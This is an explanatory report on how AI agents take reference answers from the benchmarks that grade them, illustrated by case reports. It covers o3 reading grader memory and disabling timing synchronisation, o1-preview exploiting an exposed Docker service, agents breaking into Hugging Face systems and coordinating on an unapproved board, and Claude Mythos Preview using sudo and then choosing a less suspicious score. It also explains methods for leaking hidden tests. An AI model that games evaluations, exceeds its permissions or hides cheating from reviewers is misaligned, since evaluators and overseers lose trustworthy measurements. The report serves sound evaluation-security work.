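# How AI agents take reference answers from the environments that test them

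## Why the answer is often within the agent's reach

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and looking at the results until it submits something. Developers and independent evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that a program, the grader, scores automatically. The grader scores each submission against a reference answer, usually a correct output, a secret string or a set of tests that contain the expected values. Agents sometimes find the reference answer in the environment and submit it, which is called answer extraction here. It is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a measure instead of doing the work.

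In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the evaluator built. CAISI's *Background* to the same work adds that whether a solution counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. By this definition, it doesn't matter whether an agent opens an answer file by accident or goes looking for it, because both spoil the score.

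### One run from start to score

A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it through a task. Harbor is one such framework, and its *Task Structure* describes a task as a folder containing an instruction, an environment definition, tests and, optionally, a worked solution. The harness builds a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine, from the environment definition, and the agent works there until it stops or runs out of time. The harness then copies the tests into the sandbox and runs a test script. The script writes the score, typically 1 for success or 0 for failure, to a reward file that Harbor reads.

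In Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the scoring code instead runs in the evaluation's own process. According to Inspect's *Sandboxing* documentation, only the work that this code explicitly requests happens inside the sandbox. A scorer that compares the agent's final message with a stored string therefore doesn't need to put that string in the sandbox. But in many tasks the agent has to write a working program, which the scorer must then run. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, note that an Inspect scorer typically runs the program in the same sandbox where the agent worked, among any files and processes the agent left behind.

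Evaluators need a reference answer for most tasks. A few tasks can be graded by a rule instead. For example, a grader can check that a list is in order and contains the right elements without storing the correct list. But nobody can confirm a secret string without having the string, or confirm that a patch fixes a bug without some record of how the fixed program should behave. So the evaluator writes down the expected results or supplies a reference program that computes them during grading. Houlamy and colleagues give an example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The agent must extend a scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". The tests contain the value "ace", so an agent that reads them can write "ace" into its program without implementing the feature.

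### Where the answer can sit

- The grader's source code often contains the expected values, or a formula that yields them. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the agent could see the entire scoring function, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* explains. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.
- A grader that computes the answer before it calls the agent's program has that answer in its running memory. OpenAI's model o3 once took it from there, by tracing back through the functions that were waiting for its code to finish.
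- Files on disk can hold it by design or by oversight. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution string in a task's configuration file.
- A software repository's history records later versions as well as earlier ones, if the evaluator copied it after the developers had fixed the bug. The fix is then a few commands away.
- Another container may hold it on purpose. In a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise, the solver must find a secret string, the flag, in a target system. Inspect's documentation shows how to place a flag file in a second container called "victim". The agent is supposed to get at it by attacking the target, and any easier route is a leak.
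- The web has walkthroughs of old security competitions, newer releases of the software that the agent is repairing, and copies of the benchmarks themselves.

The same answer can be in several of these places at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that all 5,000 questions and answers in one part of NetArena, a benchmark for network management, were in a public code repository. An agent could read them in a local copy of the repository or download them, and a model might already have been trained on them, so locking down the sandbox would block only some of these routes.

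### One task, three layouts

How much an agent can read depends on where the answer and the grader are, when they arrive, and what the agent has permission to open. Suppose an agent must write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. Any current model can do this, so the task stands in for something harder. The grader has twenty held-out tests, which count towards the score and which the agent should not see. In one test, the input is 7, −2, 7, 0 and the correct output is −2, 0, 7, 7. If the agent had all twenty inputs and outputs, it could submit a function that looks up each input in a table instead of sorting it.

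| Layout | What the agent can read while it works | What its function can read during grading |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and answers in the sandbox throughout | Test inputs, expected lists, scoring code | The same, and the grader's memory if they share a process |
| Tests copied in after the agent stops | The instruction and its own files | Test inputs, expected lists, and the grader's memory if they share a process |
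| Expected lists kept off every machine that runs the agent's code | The instruction and its own files | Test inputs only |

When everything is in one sandbox, extracting the answers takes no skill. The agent lists the folders, opens the test file and copies the pairs. It may do this as a normal part of exploring an unfamiliar project.

File permissions can limit what the agent can reach. METR's *Implementation* guide for task authors has the agent run as an ordinary user who cannot open the administrator's files, so a task can keep a secret on the same machine. A task can also keep it on a separate virtual machine that the agent cannot log in to. File permissions on a shared machine protect the secret only while the agent remains an ordinary user. Inspect's documentation warns evaluators not to rely on this protection, because a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container.

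Copying the tests in late keeps the agent from browsing them. The *task overview* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, tells contributors to leave test scripts out of the sandbox image, and the harness copies them in once the agent has finished. An agent working on the sorting task therefore has no expected lists to find.

But the agent's function will run later, alongside the tests. When the grader calls it, the function could open the test folder, find the list it has just received, and return the expected result. Houlamy and colleagues make the general point that the agent keeps acting through its code after it has stopped working. The agent would have to write that code without having seen the tests, which is harder than copying from an open file, but Harbor's public documentation gives the folder's path.

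Since May 2026, Harbor (2026) has also let task authors grade in a second sandbox. The harness copies only the files the author has named into it, so altered tools and leftover processes stay in the first sandbox. How well this protects the answer depends on what the agent submits. If the agent submits a finished result, such as a file containing one number, the grader can read it without running any of the agent's code, and the expected value stays secret. In the sorting task, however, the agent submits a function, which the grader must run in the second sandbox. If the expected lists are there too, the function can read them just as before.

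The remaining layout runs the function on one machine and judges its output on another. The first machine receives the function and the test inputs, and sends back the output. The second holds the expected lists, and a trusted program there compares them with the output. Houlamy and colleagues built their grading framework, SplitBench, on this division. A function that took complete control of its own machine would find 7, −2, 7, 0 but not the correct output, so it would have to sort the numbers or get them sorted somehow. But if the task required a hand-written sorting method and the function called the programming language's built-in one, comparing outputs would not reveal this. The layout also doesn't help if the twenty pairs are already public.

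### Extraction, tampering and recall

In answer extraction, the agent obtains an answer that should have been secret. The grader works correctly, and the submission matches because the agent had the answer. Tampering instead means changing the tests, the grader or its records so that unsolved work passes. In the sorting task, the lookup table is an example of extraction. Editing the tests to accept any list or writing a 1 into the reward file would be tampering, and the agent could do either without learning the correct lists.

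A defence that stops an agent from editing the tests may not stop it from reading the answers. Making the test files read-only, for example, leaves every expected value readable. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software, CAISI saw several models edit the test files. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. But restoring the files doesn't stop agents from looking up future versions of the code in the repository history, which other users of the benchmark had seen them do.

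Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured this independence directly. They ran a scripted attacker on three machine-learning tasks, where it tried both to alter the evaluation script and to read held-out data during training. They ran each condition 120 times with each of two language models. Without defences, both attacks succeeded every time. When they computed the score with a clean external copy of the evaluation code, tampering never succeeded and the data leak always did. When they blocked access to the held-out data instead, the results reversed. The two defences together stopped both attacks.

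The same study also ran the models without an attack script, giving them an ordinary instruction to improve the metric. They tried to alter the evaluation in half the runs but never touched the held-out data. The models were open and one was very small, so the proportions may not carry over to stronger agents. Still, the results suggest that a tampering rate is not a reliable estimate of extraction.

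A single exploit can both take the reference answer and tamper with the grader's measurements. In the o3 case, the task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the grader checked correctness and speed. The submission took the correct result from the grader's memory and switched off the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

Published categories do not always match this distinction. CAISI's "solution contamination" is close to extraction, though it covers answers from the web as well as from the environment. Its "grader gaming" is much broader than tampering because it includes incorrect work that passes a weak test. For example, if the sorting tests checked only the length of the returned list, a function that returned its input unchanged would pass without a leaked answer or an altered grader. A percentage for grader gaming, or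 for reward hacking in general, may therefore include little or no extraction.

A model whose training data included a benchmark's solutions may instead recall one without reading anything in the sandbox that it should not have. CAISI distinguishes this from contamination during the run, which can happen even when the task is newer than the model and recall is impossible. In the transcript (the full record of an agent's messages, commands and outputs), extraction normally appears as a command that opened or searched something, while recall may leave only a correct answer with too little work before it. The two are harder to tell apart once an answer is public and the agent has web access. In adversarial trials of SplitBench, 64 attempts passed without solving the task, and Houlamy and colleagues put 12 of them in a single class for public answers, whether the agent had remembered them or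 looked them up.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report, such as METR's account of o3, shows that an agent did something at least once. Evaluators tend to publish striking cases, so counting published cases gives little idea of how common the behaviour is.

Measuring how often agents cheat requires reviewing transcripts in bulk. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using language models to score each transcript against a list of known cheating risks, with examples of what to include and exclude. People then checked the successful cases. The resulting rate covers only the cheating that was detected. Hamin and Edelman give their percentages as lower bounds, and when METR tried two detection methods on the same set of runs, each missed cases that the other caught. The rate also depends on whether an audit counts successes or attempts. The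 attempt rate is the share of runs in which an agent tries a forbidden or unintended shortcut, whether or not it works. On one METR task, the agent often wrote code to read answers that did not exist, and METR decided, with some hesitation, to count this.

Audits are poor at explaining why reward hacking is more common in some tasks than in others. METR found it more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another of its task sets, and suggested that the visible scoring function might be the reason. It also noted that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two sets used different supporting software. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one factor and keeping the others constant, as Atinafu and Cohen did with their defences.

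In a deliberate attack, the researcher sets out to break the benchmark. Wang and colleagues directed a coding agent to look for exploits in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a task. They allowed only the information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation, so ordinary agents could use the same exploits. An attack cannot measure how often an agent told to solve the task would do so. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attacker, or the same one with a larger budget, might have found an exploit.

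## Case reports: answers taken from scoring code and program memory

The o3 submission mentioned above is the best-documented case of a model taking an answer from a grader while the grader was running. METR published it in June 2025 with other examples from its tests of o3. The model did not need a leaked file or special permissions.

### An answer in the grader's variables

METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). The kernel had to compute prefix sums, in which each output number is the total of the inputs so far. For example, 3, 1, 4, 1 becomes 3, 4, 8, 9. GPU programs usually take and return such lists as tensors, or arrays of numbers. The grader first computed the correct output tensor. It then timed o3's function on the same input and compared the two outputs.

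All of this happened in one Python process. When one function calls another, the caller pauses until the called function returns. Python keeps a record of each paused function, called a frame, which includes the function's local variables. The frames form a chain, the call stack, from the function now running back to the start of the program. Suppose the grader keeps the input in a variable named `numbers` and the correct output, 3, 4, 8, 9, in one named `expected`. It passes only `numbers` to the submission, but it still needs `expected` for the comparison, so the correct output stays in the grader's frame while the submission runs.

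In Python, a function can read its caller's variables, even though it normally can't refer to them by name. The Python documentation's *inspect* page lists an attribute of each frame that leads to its caller's frame, so code can follow these links up the stack and read the variables at every level. Debuggers rely on this, and so does some ordinary software. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* explains that Pydantic, a library for checking data, used to walk the stack to find out which part of a program had called it. An evaluator therefore can't treat every use of the call stack as cheating.

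o3's submission searched the stack for the precomputed tensor and returned it. If the search failed, it ran a genuine kernel. Anyone who tried the function outside the grader would have got a properly computed answer, so a spot check of the output would not have exposed the shortcut. But o3 did not hide what it had done. Its comments in the code explained that the function returned the reference tensor and did no work on the GPU, and when METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

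The leak was possible because the grader computed the correct output before calling the submission. In the reverse order, the stack would have held no finished tensor. The submission could perhaps have found the trusted function and called that instead, but the computation would have counted toward its measured time. Changing the order is only a partial fix, because graders often call a function several times. If they reuse an input and have kept the result from an earlier round, the submission can take that result in the next one. Running the submission in a separate process puts the grader's variables out of reach of this method.

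The timer tampering mentioned earlier worked because a computer's main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting. A program that times a kernel therefore has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. o3's code disabled this wait, called synchronisation, as soon as the grader loaded the file. The shortcut would have worked without the tampering, because returning a ready-made tensor takes almost no time even when timed correctly. Repairing only the timer would still have left the grader's answers exposed.

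In two other examples, o3 used similar access to tamper with the grading instead of taking an answer. For one task, it returned an object that counted as equal to anything the grader compared it with. For another, it replaced the function that evaluated its programs with one that always reported success. Moving the reference answer elsewhere would not have prevented either.

### Copying the reference model

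In the RE-Bench task Optimize LLM Foundry, the reference answer is an entire trained model. The agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) and must make the script run faster without changing the resulting model.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a replication that a participant in an AI safety course posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the scoring rule. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, and lower is better. A solution is valid only if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are close enough to those of a reference model. The grader takes the difference between each new weight *w* and the corresponding reference weight *r*, ignores the sign, and adds up the results:

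Σ |*wᵢ* − *rᵢ*| < 5.3

The rule allows some difference because a legitimate speed-up can change the order of arithmetic operations, which produces small rounding errors. But the agent could read the reference model, so it could write a script that skipped the training and copied the reference weights into the output folder. The sum of the differences is then exactly zero, so the copy passes the check by a wider margin than an honestly trained model, and copying takes far less time than training.

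This is a simple form of answer extraction. The grader correctly measured the time and found that the weights matched, but it did not check whether any training had taken place. An honest agent also has some use for the reference, because it needs to know whether a change to the script has damaged the result. But it needs only the size of the difference, which a scoring service on another machine could supply without revealing the weights. An evaluator could also train a new reference on new data after the agent had finished, which would make the old weights useless but require another training run.

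The replication ran the task ten times with o3, and a language model judge marked all ten runs as reward hacking. The little of o3's reasoning that was visible included a remark that real training was unnecessary for scoring. The result supports METR's, with some limits. The replication used METR's Inspect adaptation of the task, and the judge had been tried on only a few examples. The judge also looked for any exploitation of the evaluation, so o3 may not have copied a model in all ten runs.

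### How often o3 hacked, and on which tasks

METR measured how often o3 reward hacked in pre-release tests of an earlier version, and saw similar results with the released version. The rate was 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks, which implies roughly 30% on RE-Bench, given the 43-fold difference mentioned earlier. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every one of METR's runs. This was probably the fine-tuning task, since the replication describes it as the most hackable of the set and puts METR's rate for it at almost 100%.

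These figures include tampering and failed attempts, so they do not measure how often agents took reference answers. But copying the reference is the obvious shortcut in the fine-tuning task, which suggests that extraction made up a substantial part of the RE-Bench total.

A single average for each task set cannot separate the effects of the three causes METR suggested, which are the visible scoring function, harder tasks and different supporting software. METR thought that seeing the function might have prompted o3 to think about exploits. If so, hiding it should reduce the hacking rate on the same tasks. If task difficulty was the cause, the rate should stay high with the function hidden, and o3 should hack more on the hardest HCAST tasks than on the easiest.

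Other differences between the sets could have widened the gap. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, and many of its tasks are simply pass or fail, while on RE-Bench an implausibly fast program can earn an implausibly good score. METR also read every run in the three RE-Bench task families where high scores had revealed hacking, but relied on a language model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well METR detected hacking in each set.

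The RE-Bench average may also be high largely because of how a few tasks are set up. If one task leaves a reference model where the agent can copy it, and the agent does so every time, that task raises the average. Whether the agent can see the scoring code could then matter less than whether the code leads it to an answer it can use. The published averages are also compatible with this explanation.

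### Searching for answers that did not exist

The METR task mentioned earlier, in which the agent looked for nonexistent answers, is called Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest. The agent builds a program that solves programming-contest problems in Rust. In many runs, it wrongly assumed that the problems came with answers. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the model might have learned this habit by exploiting tasks during training.

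In these runs, the agent tried to take an answer even though it had no opportunity to do so. Removing an answer from the sandbox therefore prevents extraction but not necessarily attempts, and a task with no successful extraction may still have a high attempt rate. That rate matters to an evaluator who wants to predict what the same agent would do in an environment with weaker protection.

The runs are weaker evidence of an intention to cheat. Public collections of contest problems often include solutions, so an agent that has seen many of them could expect solutions here too and treat them as ordinary data. The agent may also have thought it had an opportunity, because if it had read the scoring function, it knew that something would check its programs and could have inferred that the expected answers were nearby. The agent's expectations may have influenced its behaviour more than the actual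 contents of the environment.

Opportunity alone doesn't explain METR's results either, because many people who could have exploited the environment apparently did not. METR pays people to attempt the same tasks and gives them a financial incentive to score well, yet it knew of only one case in which a person had hacked a task the way the models did. The comparison is imperfect because people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw them do.

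METR attributes this tendency to training. A model receives no reward from METR's evaluations, so it must have acquired the behaviour earlier. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model learns to copy answers if copying earns a high score.

*Kevin* (2025) reports that the kernel-writing model of the same name could exploit its training harness by copying the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. The reference was the code the model had been asked to replace, so it did not have to find a hidden answer. Training would have rewarded the copying if the developers had not added strict rule-based checks to prevent it. The case shows how a model could learn to copy reference answers, but it is not evidence about how OpenAI trained o3.

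### Answers left behind in GPU memory

o3 had to search for the tensor it returned. A submission can also receive an answer without searching, if the grader leaves it in memory that the submission then reuses. Two groups reported this in February 2025, four months before METR's post on o3. Both were using KernelBench, a benchmark that gives a model ordinary code written with the machine-learning library PyTorch and asks for a faster GPU kernel with the same output.

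When a program no longer needs a tensor, PyTorch may reuse its block of memory for the next piece of code that requests the same amount. PyTorch does not always erase the old contents first, because erasing takes time and the new code will normally overwrite them. If the grader has just released a block containing the correct result and the submission requests a block of the same size, the submission may receive the one with the answer and can simply return it unchanged.

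*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's maintainers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common form of reward hacking in which the kernel does nothing, but the memory the grader inspects already contains the correct output.

On 14 February 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* reported one such result. METR had built an agent that made up to 300 attempts at each problem. When METR inspected the solutions by hand, it removed one that was much too fast. METR believed that this solution had received the memory used by the correct reference, and so had the answer without computing it.

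Six days later the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that had benefited from a memory leak without the company noticing. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how several language models translated PyTorch code into kernels and then tried to make the kernels faster. In each round, the system tested four new kernels, kept those that gave correct results, and showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round.

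An outside user known as main_horse tested some of the published kernels and found that the system had been cheating. Lange and colleagues acknowledge in an amended version of the paper that a memory exploit in the evaluation code let the system avoid the correctness check in "a small percentage of cases". Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana had caught a related problem before the announcement and thrown out some early results because the system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

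Sakana's description of the exploit does not identify the memory involved, but porridgeraisin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, offered a reconstruction. In the example, the reference code multiplied two matrices and then set every number above the diagonal of the product to zero. The grader kept the final result for its comparison, so the memory block holding it could not be reused. But it released the block holding the product from the first step, which was no longer needed. The submission ran next, requested a block of the same shape, and received the one that still held the product.

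A discarded intermediate result usually differs from the answer, but in KernelBench's task on multiplying two square matrices with only zeros above the diagonal, the leftover product would match the expected output exactly. For example, multiplying a matrix with the rows 2, 0 and 1, 3 by one with the rows 1, 0 and 4, 5 gives the rows 2, 0 and 13, 15. The product already has a zero above the diagonal, so the second step, which sets the entries there to zero, changes nothing. The same is true for any two matrices of this kind that are the same size.

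This reconstruction fits what METR and the KernelBench maintainers described, but it is one reader's explanation of one kernel. Other kernels may have received different leftover data from memory.

Intention is also harder to infer here than in the o3 case, where the code contained a function whose purpose was to find the reference tensor. A kernel that returns uncleared memory could be the product of a simple bug, in which the model meant to write its results into the block but failed, and the old contents happened to be correct. Sakana's search could then have spread the bug to other kernels. A kernel that passes the check without doing any work is likely to be among the fastest, so the system would have shown it to the models as one of the best examples to build on, even if no model understood why it was fast.

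### Which of Sakana's claims fell

Sakana had said its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. In a statement issued within days and quoted in Halfacree's article, the company apologised, said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promised to revise its paper and results. A Nikkei Asia report, summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, gave the chief executive's preliminary estimate of the real gain as closer to 10% to 100%. At the top of that range, a kernel would be twice as fast as the original.

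The amended February paper still contains the original figures, including a median speed-up of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. That is 52% faster, which is within the chief executive's range. The correction therefore affected the largest claimed speed-ups much more than the typical one.

In September 2025 Sakana published a revised paper with new experiments, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded more than 80 tasks they considered contaminated. They used different language models and a different procedure from February's, so these figures are not a recalculation of the earlier results.

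Nor does the fall measure how much the system gained from reused memory. Lange and colleagues excluded tasks for flaws such as outputs that barely depended on the input or reference code that was needlessly slow. They give two examples of kernels that exploited such flaws:

- One kernel was 51 times as fast as the reference at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, an operation for which Sakana had claimed a speed-up of about 57 times in February. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row by one number. The kernel did exactly that, while the reference code took a much slower route to the same result.
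- Another was about 124 times as fast. Its task included a step called softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The task applied softmax to a list with a single entry, so the result was always 1, and the kernel had this value written into it.

Neither kernel took an answer from the grader. The diagonal-matrix kernel computed the correct result by a sensible method, and its speed-up was misleading only because the comparison was poor. The softmax kernel exploited an answer that anyone could derive from the task description. Both kernels would have kept their scores even if an evaluator had cleared all GPU memory and moved the reference to another machine.

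To catch kernels that return leftover memory, the KernelBench maintainers recommend checking whether a kernel finished faster than the hardware allows. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. The Nvidia H100, the GPU in their example, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations of this type per second, so a kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds cannot have done the multiplication. The check can catch an extracted answer even if no one knows where it came from, but it only works for tasks whose minimum amount of computation the evaluator can calculate. It would also miss a kernel that returned the leftover result after a short delay.

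## Case reports: answers found in files, containers and hidden source code

In the kernel cases, the answer was available only while the grading program kept it in memory. An answer saved in a file stays there, so an agent may have hours to find it. File permissions determine whether the agent can read it, and evaluators sometimes set them wrongly.

### A flag in a container that would not start

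OpenAI published an early case in September 2024 with the release of its reasoning model o1-preview. The *o1 system card*, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, covers more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges. In one of them, the model had to find a security flaw in software running in a separate container, break in over the network and read the flag from a file. But a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure stopped the container from starting, so the model had nothing to attack.

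The model in this run was a version of o1-preview without the final safety training. When it could not connect to its target, it treated this as a possible network fault and scanned the network for the target. It found the control interface of Docker, the software running the containers. Docker works through a background service on the host, the machine that the containers share. A program that can send requests to this service can start containers and read their output. OpenAI had not intended the model to have access to the service, but a configuration error exposed it.

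The model listed the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to find out why it had failed. It then started a new copy with a different start-up command, which printed the flag file. Docker keeps a log of what each container prints, and the model read the flag in that log.

The flag was in the right place, inside the target. Container isolation stops a program in one container from opening files in another, but it offers no protection from someone who controls Docker itself. The model could get the flag because it could send commands to Docker, so moving the flag to another container on the same host would not have helped, but blocking access to Docker's interface from the model's network would have. The new copy of the target also contained the flag, which suggests that the flag came with the template or settings from which Docker builds the container. If the harness had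 added the flag after the target started running, this copy would not have contained it, though control of Docker would still expose the flag in any run where the target worked.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also saw elements of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same things, such as access and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Behaviour can fit that pattern without being harmful. The troubleshooting description fits most of the run better than its end. Restarting the target in order to attack it would have been a repair, but the model used a start-up command that printed the flag, which let it skip the exercise.

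The case is weaker evidence of a breakout than it may sound. The model used a service that someone had left open, and OpenAI says its infrastructure remained secure throughout and does not rely on Docker or the virtual machine for security. The run also did not take exceptional hacking skill. A near-final version of o1-preview solved none of the university-level challenges in twelve attempts at each.

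The run also doesn't show what the model would have done with a working target. The bug blocked the intended attack, and the configuration error gave the model another route by exposing Docker. The model might have failed if Docker had not been exposed, or attacked the target as planned if the target had worked. An evaluator could separate the effects of the two faults by repairing the target and leaving Docker exposed.

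OpenAI remarks in the same document that its models solved most of their successful challenges using shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. In one, the organisers expected an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough. The model still got that flag by defeating the challenge, so the score is some evidence of its skill, whereas the Docker run is almost no evidence of whether the model could have found the flaw in the target.

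Tasks with no known solution were also prominent in a much larger incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to exploit a piece of software to obtain a flag. To look for solutions, the agents got around the controls on internet access and broke into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved.

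OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This fits the idea that agents try other ways to get an answer when they cannot solve a task as intended, but agents also spend the longest on tasks they cannot solve, which gives them more time to come across an exploit. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident.

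Most of these agents already had the right flag, because anyone could work it out from the benchmark's public code. They continued the intrusion because they had read that the public grader also checked whether a solver had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the further intrusion did not raise their scores. An evaluator who counted only correct flags would have missed how far the agents intruded after extracting them.

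### What a submission can carry back

In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one example, the model packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

Some tasks let an agent submit a version of its work, see the result and try again. If the submitted program runs beside the tests, it may be able to read them and pass their contents back to the agent in the harness's output.

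In the sorting task, a submission could open the test folder and put its contents into an error message. If the harness returns error messages to the agent, the agent then has all twenty inputs and expected lists. Repeated submissions also make it much easier to search a folder the agent can't see directly, because the first can list the files and the second can return their contents.

A harness that returns only a score still leaks the answers, but more slowly. A program that can read the expected lists can also choose how many tests to pass, and so use the score to send the agent their contents. Suppose every entry in the lists is a whole number from −10 to 10 and the score is out of 20. The program can send any entry by adding 10 to it and passing that many tests. Scores of 8, 10, 17 and 17 in four successive submissions would give the agent the list −2, 0, 7, 7. If the harness reported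 only pass or fail, the agent would learn the answer to one yes-or-no question per submission and would need about twenty submissions to get the same list.

Sending the answers back to the agent can be more useful than having the program return them on the spot, because the final grading may take place on a different machine or a reviewer may read the final code. An agent that already knows the answers can write them into its code and submit a program that never touches the test folder. In a large software task, the agent can also learn from the tests which features count towards the score. It could then write ordinary code for those features and leave out the rest, and the result would be hard to tell from honest but incomplete work.

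An evaluator can make this method less effective by using one set of tests for feedback and another for the final score. Keeping the expected outputs on a separate machine also helps, although a submission could still leak the inputs. The inputs are of little use for sorting, but they are more useful in a task where solving twenty particular cases by hand is easier than writing a program that solves every case.

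METR does not say in its summary which channel the exploits used or what the model did with the information. Nor does it suggest that the task was broken, so the model could probably have solved it the intended way. The model had ordinary permission to have its code run and see the result, and it used this to get information the evaluator had meant to withhold.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the test conditions may explain part of the high rate.

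### Source code that contains the answer

In another of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Source code can give an answer away without containing a list of results. For instance, if an agent has to work out a program's rule from examples, the program's source code contains that rule. METR does not report how the model reached the code, so it is unclear which part of the test setup failed. A wrong file permission, a leftover copy and a flaw in the harness would each need a different fix.

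OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes a similar case in more detail. While reviewing earlier runs, the company found that an agent had cheated on a task to recreate a software package. The agent had an interface for testing, with the original package behind it. It found a previously unknown security flaw in the interface, used the flaw to reach the original code and copied that code into its submission, which earned a high reward.

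In the fine-tuning task described earlier, the agent could simply read the reference model. Here it had no permission to read the original and had to break the interface before it could. Judging from OpenAI's description, the agent could still have written the package itself, as intended. It considered whether taking the code was allowed, then concluded that it only needed to solve the task.

Tasks of this kind are difficult to secure if the agent has to compare its work with the original program, because the evaluator must run that program at the agent's request and return its outputs while keeping its code secret. Putting the program on a separate machine removes the easy ways of reading its code, but a capable agent can still attack the interface between the two machines.

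In a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common as training went on. Most of it consisted of looking for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of the available tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model readier to use similar techniques in the security evaluations. Kevin, an earlier kernel-writing model, could earn reward by copying code in plain view, but by 2026 some agents were getting through protections first to earn it.

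### Ground-truth data behind administrator access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a run in which the correct answers were on the agent's own machine, in files that only an administrator should have been able to open. The task supplied training data and asked for predictions on test data. A grader would then compare those predictions with the correct values. The model was able to run sudo, a command that lets an ordinary user act as the administrator, and used it to find both the correct values and the scoring code.

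The agent blended the outputs of several forecasting models and used the ground truth to set the weight of each one, instead of submitting the correct values directly. Suppose two models predict 10 and 20 for a value that is really 17. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give exactly 17, but nobody could choose them reliably without knowing the answer. The blend can follow the truth more closely when the weights can change more often.

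The grader measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predictions and the correct values, so zero is perfect. With separate weights for each stretch of the data, Mythos Preview got the error down to about zero. With the same weights across all ten stretches, the error was 0.89. A third candidate had an error of 3.71, which the model judged would clearly pass. The score was pass or fail, so a lower error would earn nothing extra. The model reasoned that a result near zero might look like cheating to a human reviewer, went back and forth between the candidates, and submitted the one with 0.89.

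The submission alone showed a standard forecasting method with good but believable accuracy. The evidence of extraction was in the transcript, where the model used sudo and wrote down its reasons. Anthropic had been looking for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It notes that this run is not a typical example because the model was apparently trying to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to seem less capable.

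It was unclear whether the model was allowed to use sudo, though the score is invalid either way. Anthropic describes the sudo access as unexpected, but a comment in the task's source code mentioned that models might use this exploit and called it an "interesting capability to observe". Mythos Preview read the comment and argued that the evaluators were watching for sudo use without forbidding it. This makes the case weaker evidence that the model would break a clear rule. But the model also worried about looking suspicious, so it evidently thought a reviewer might object.

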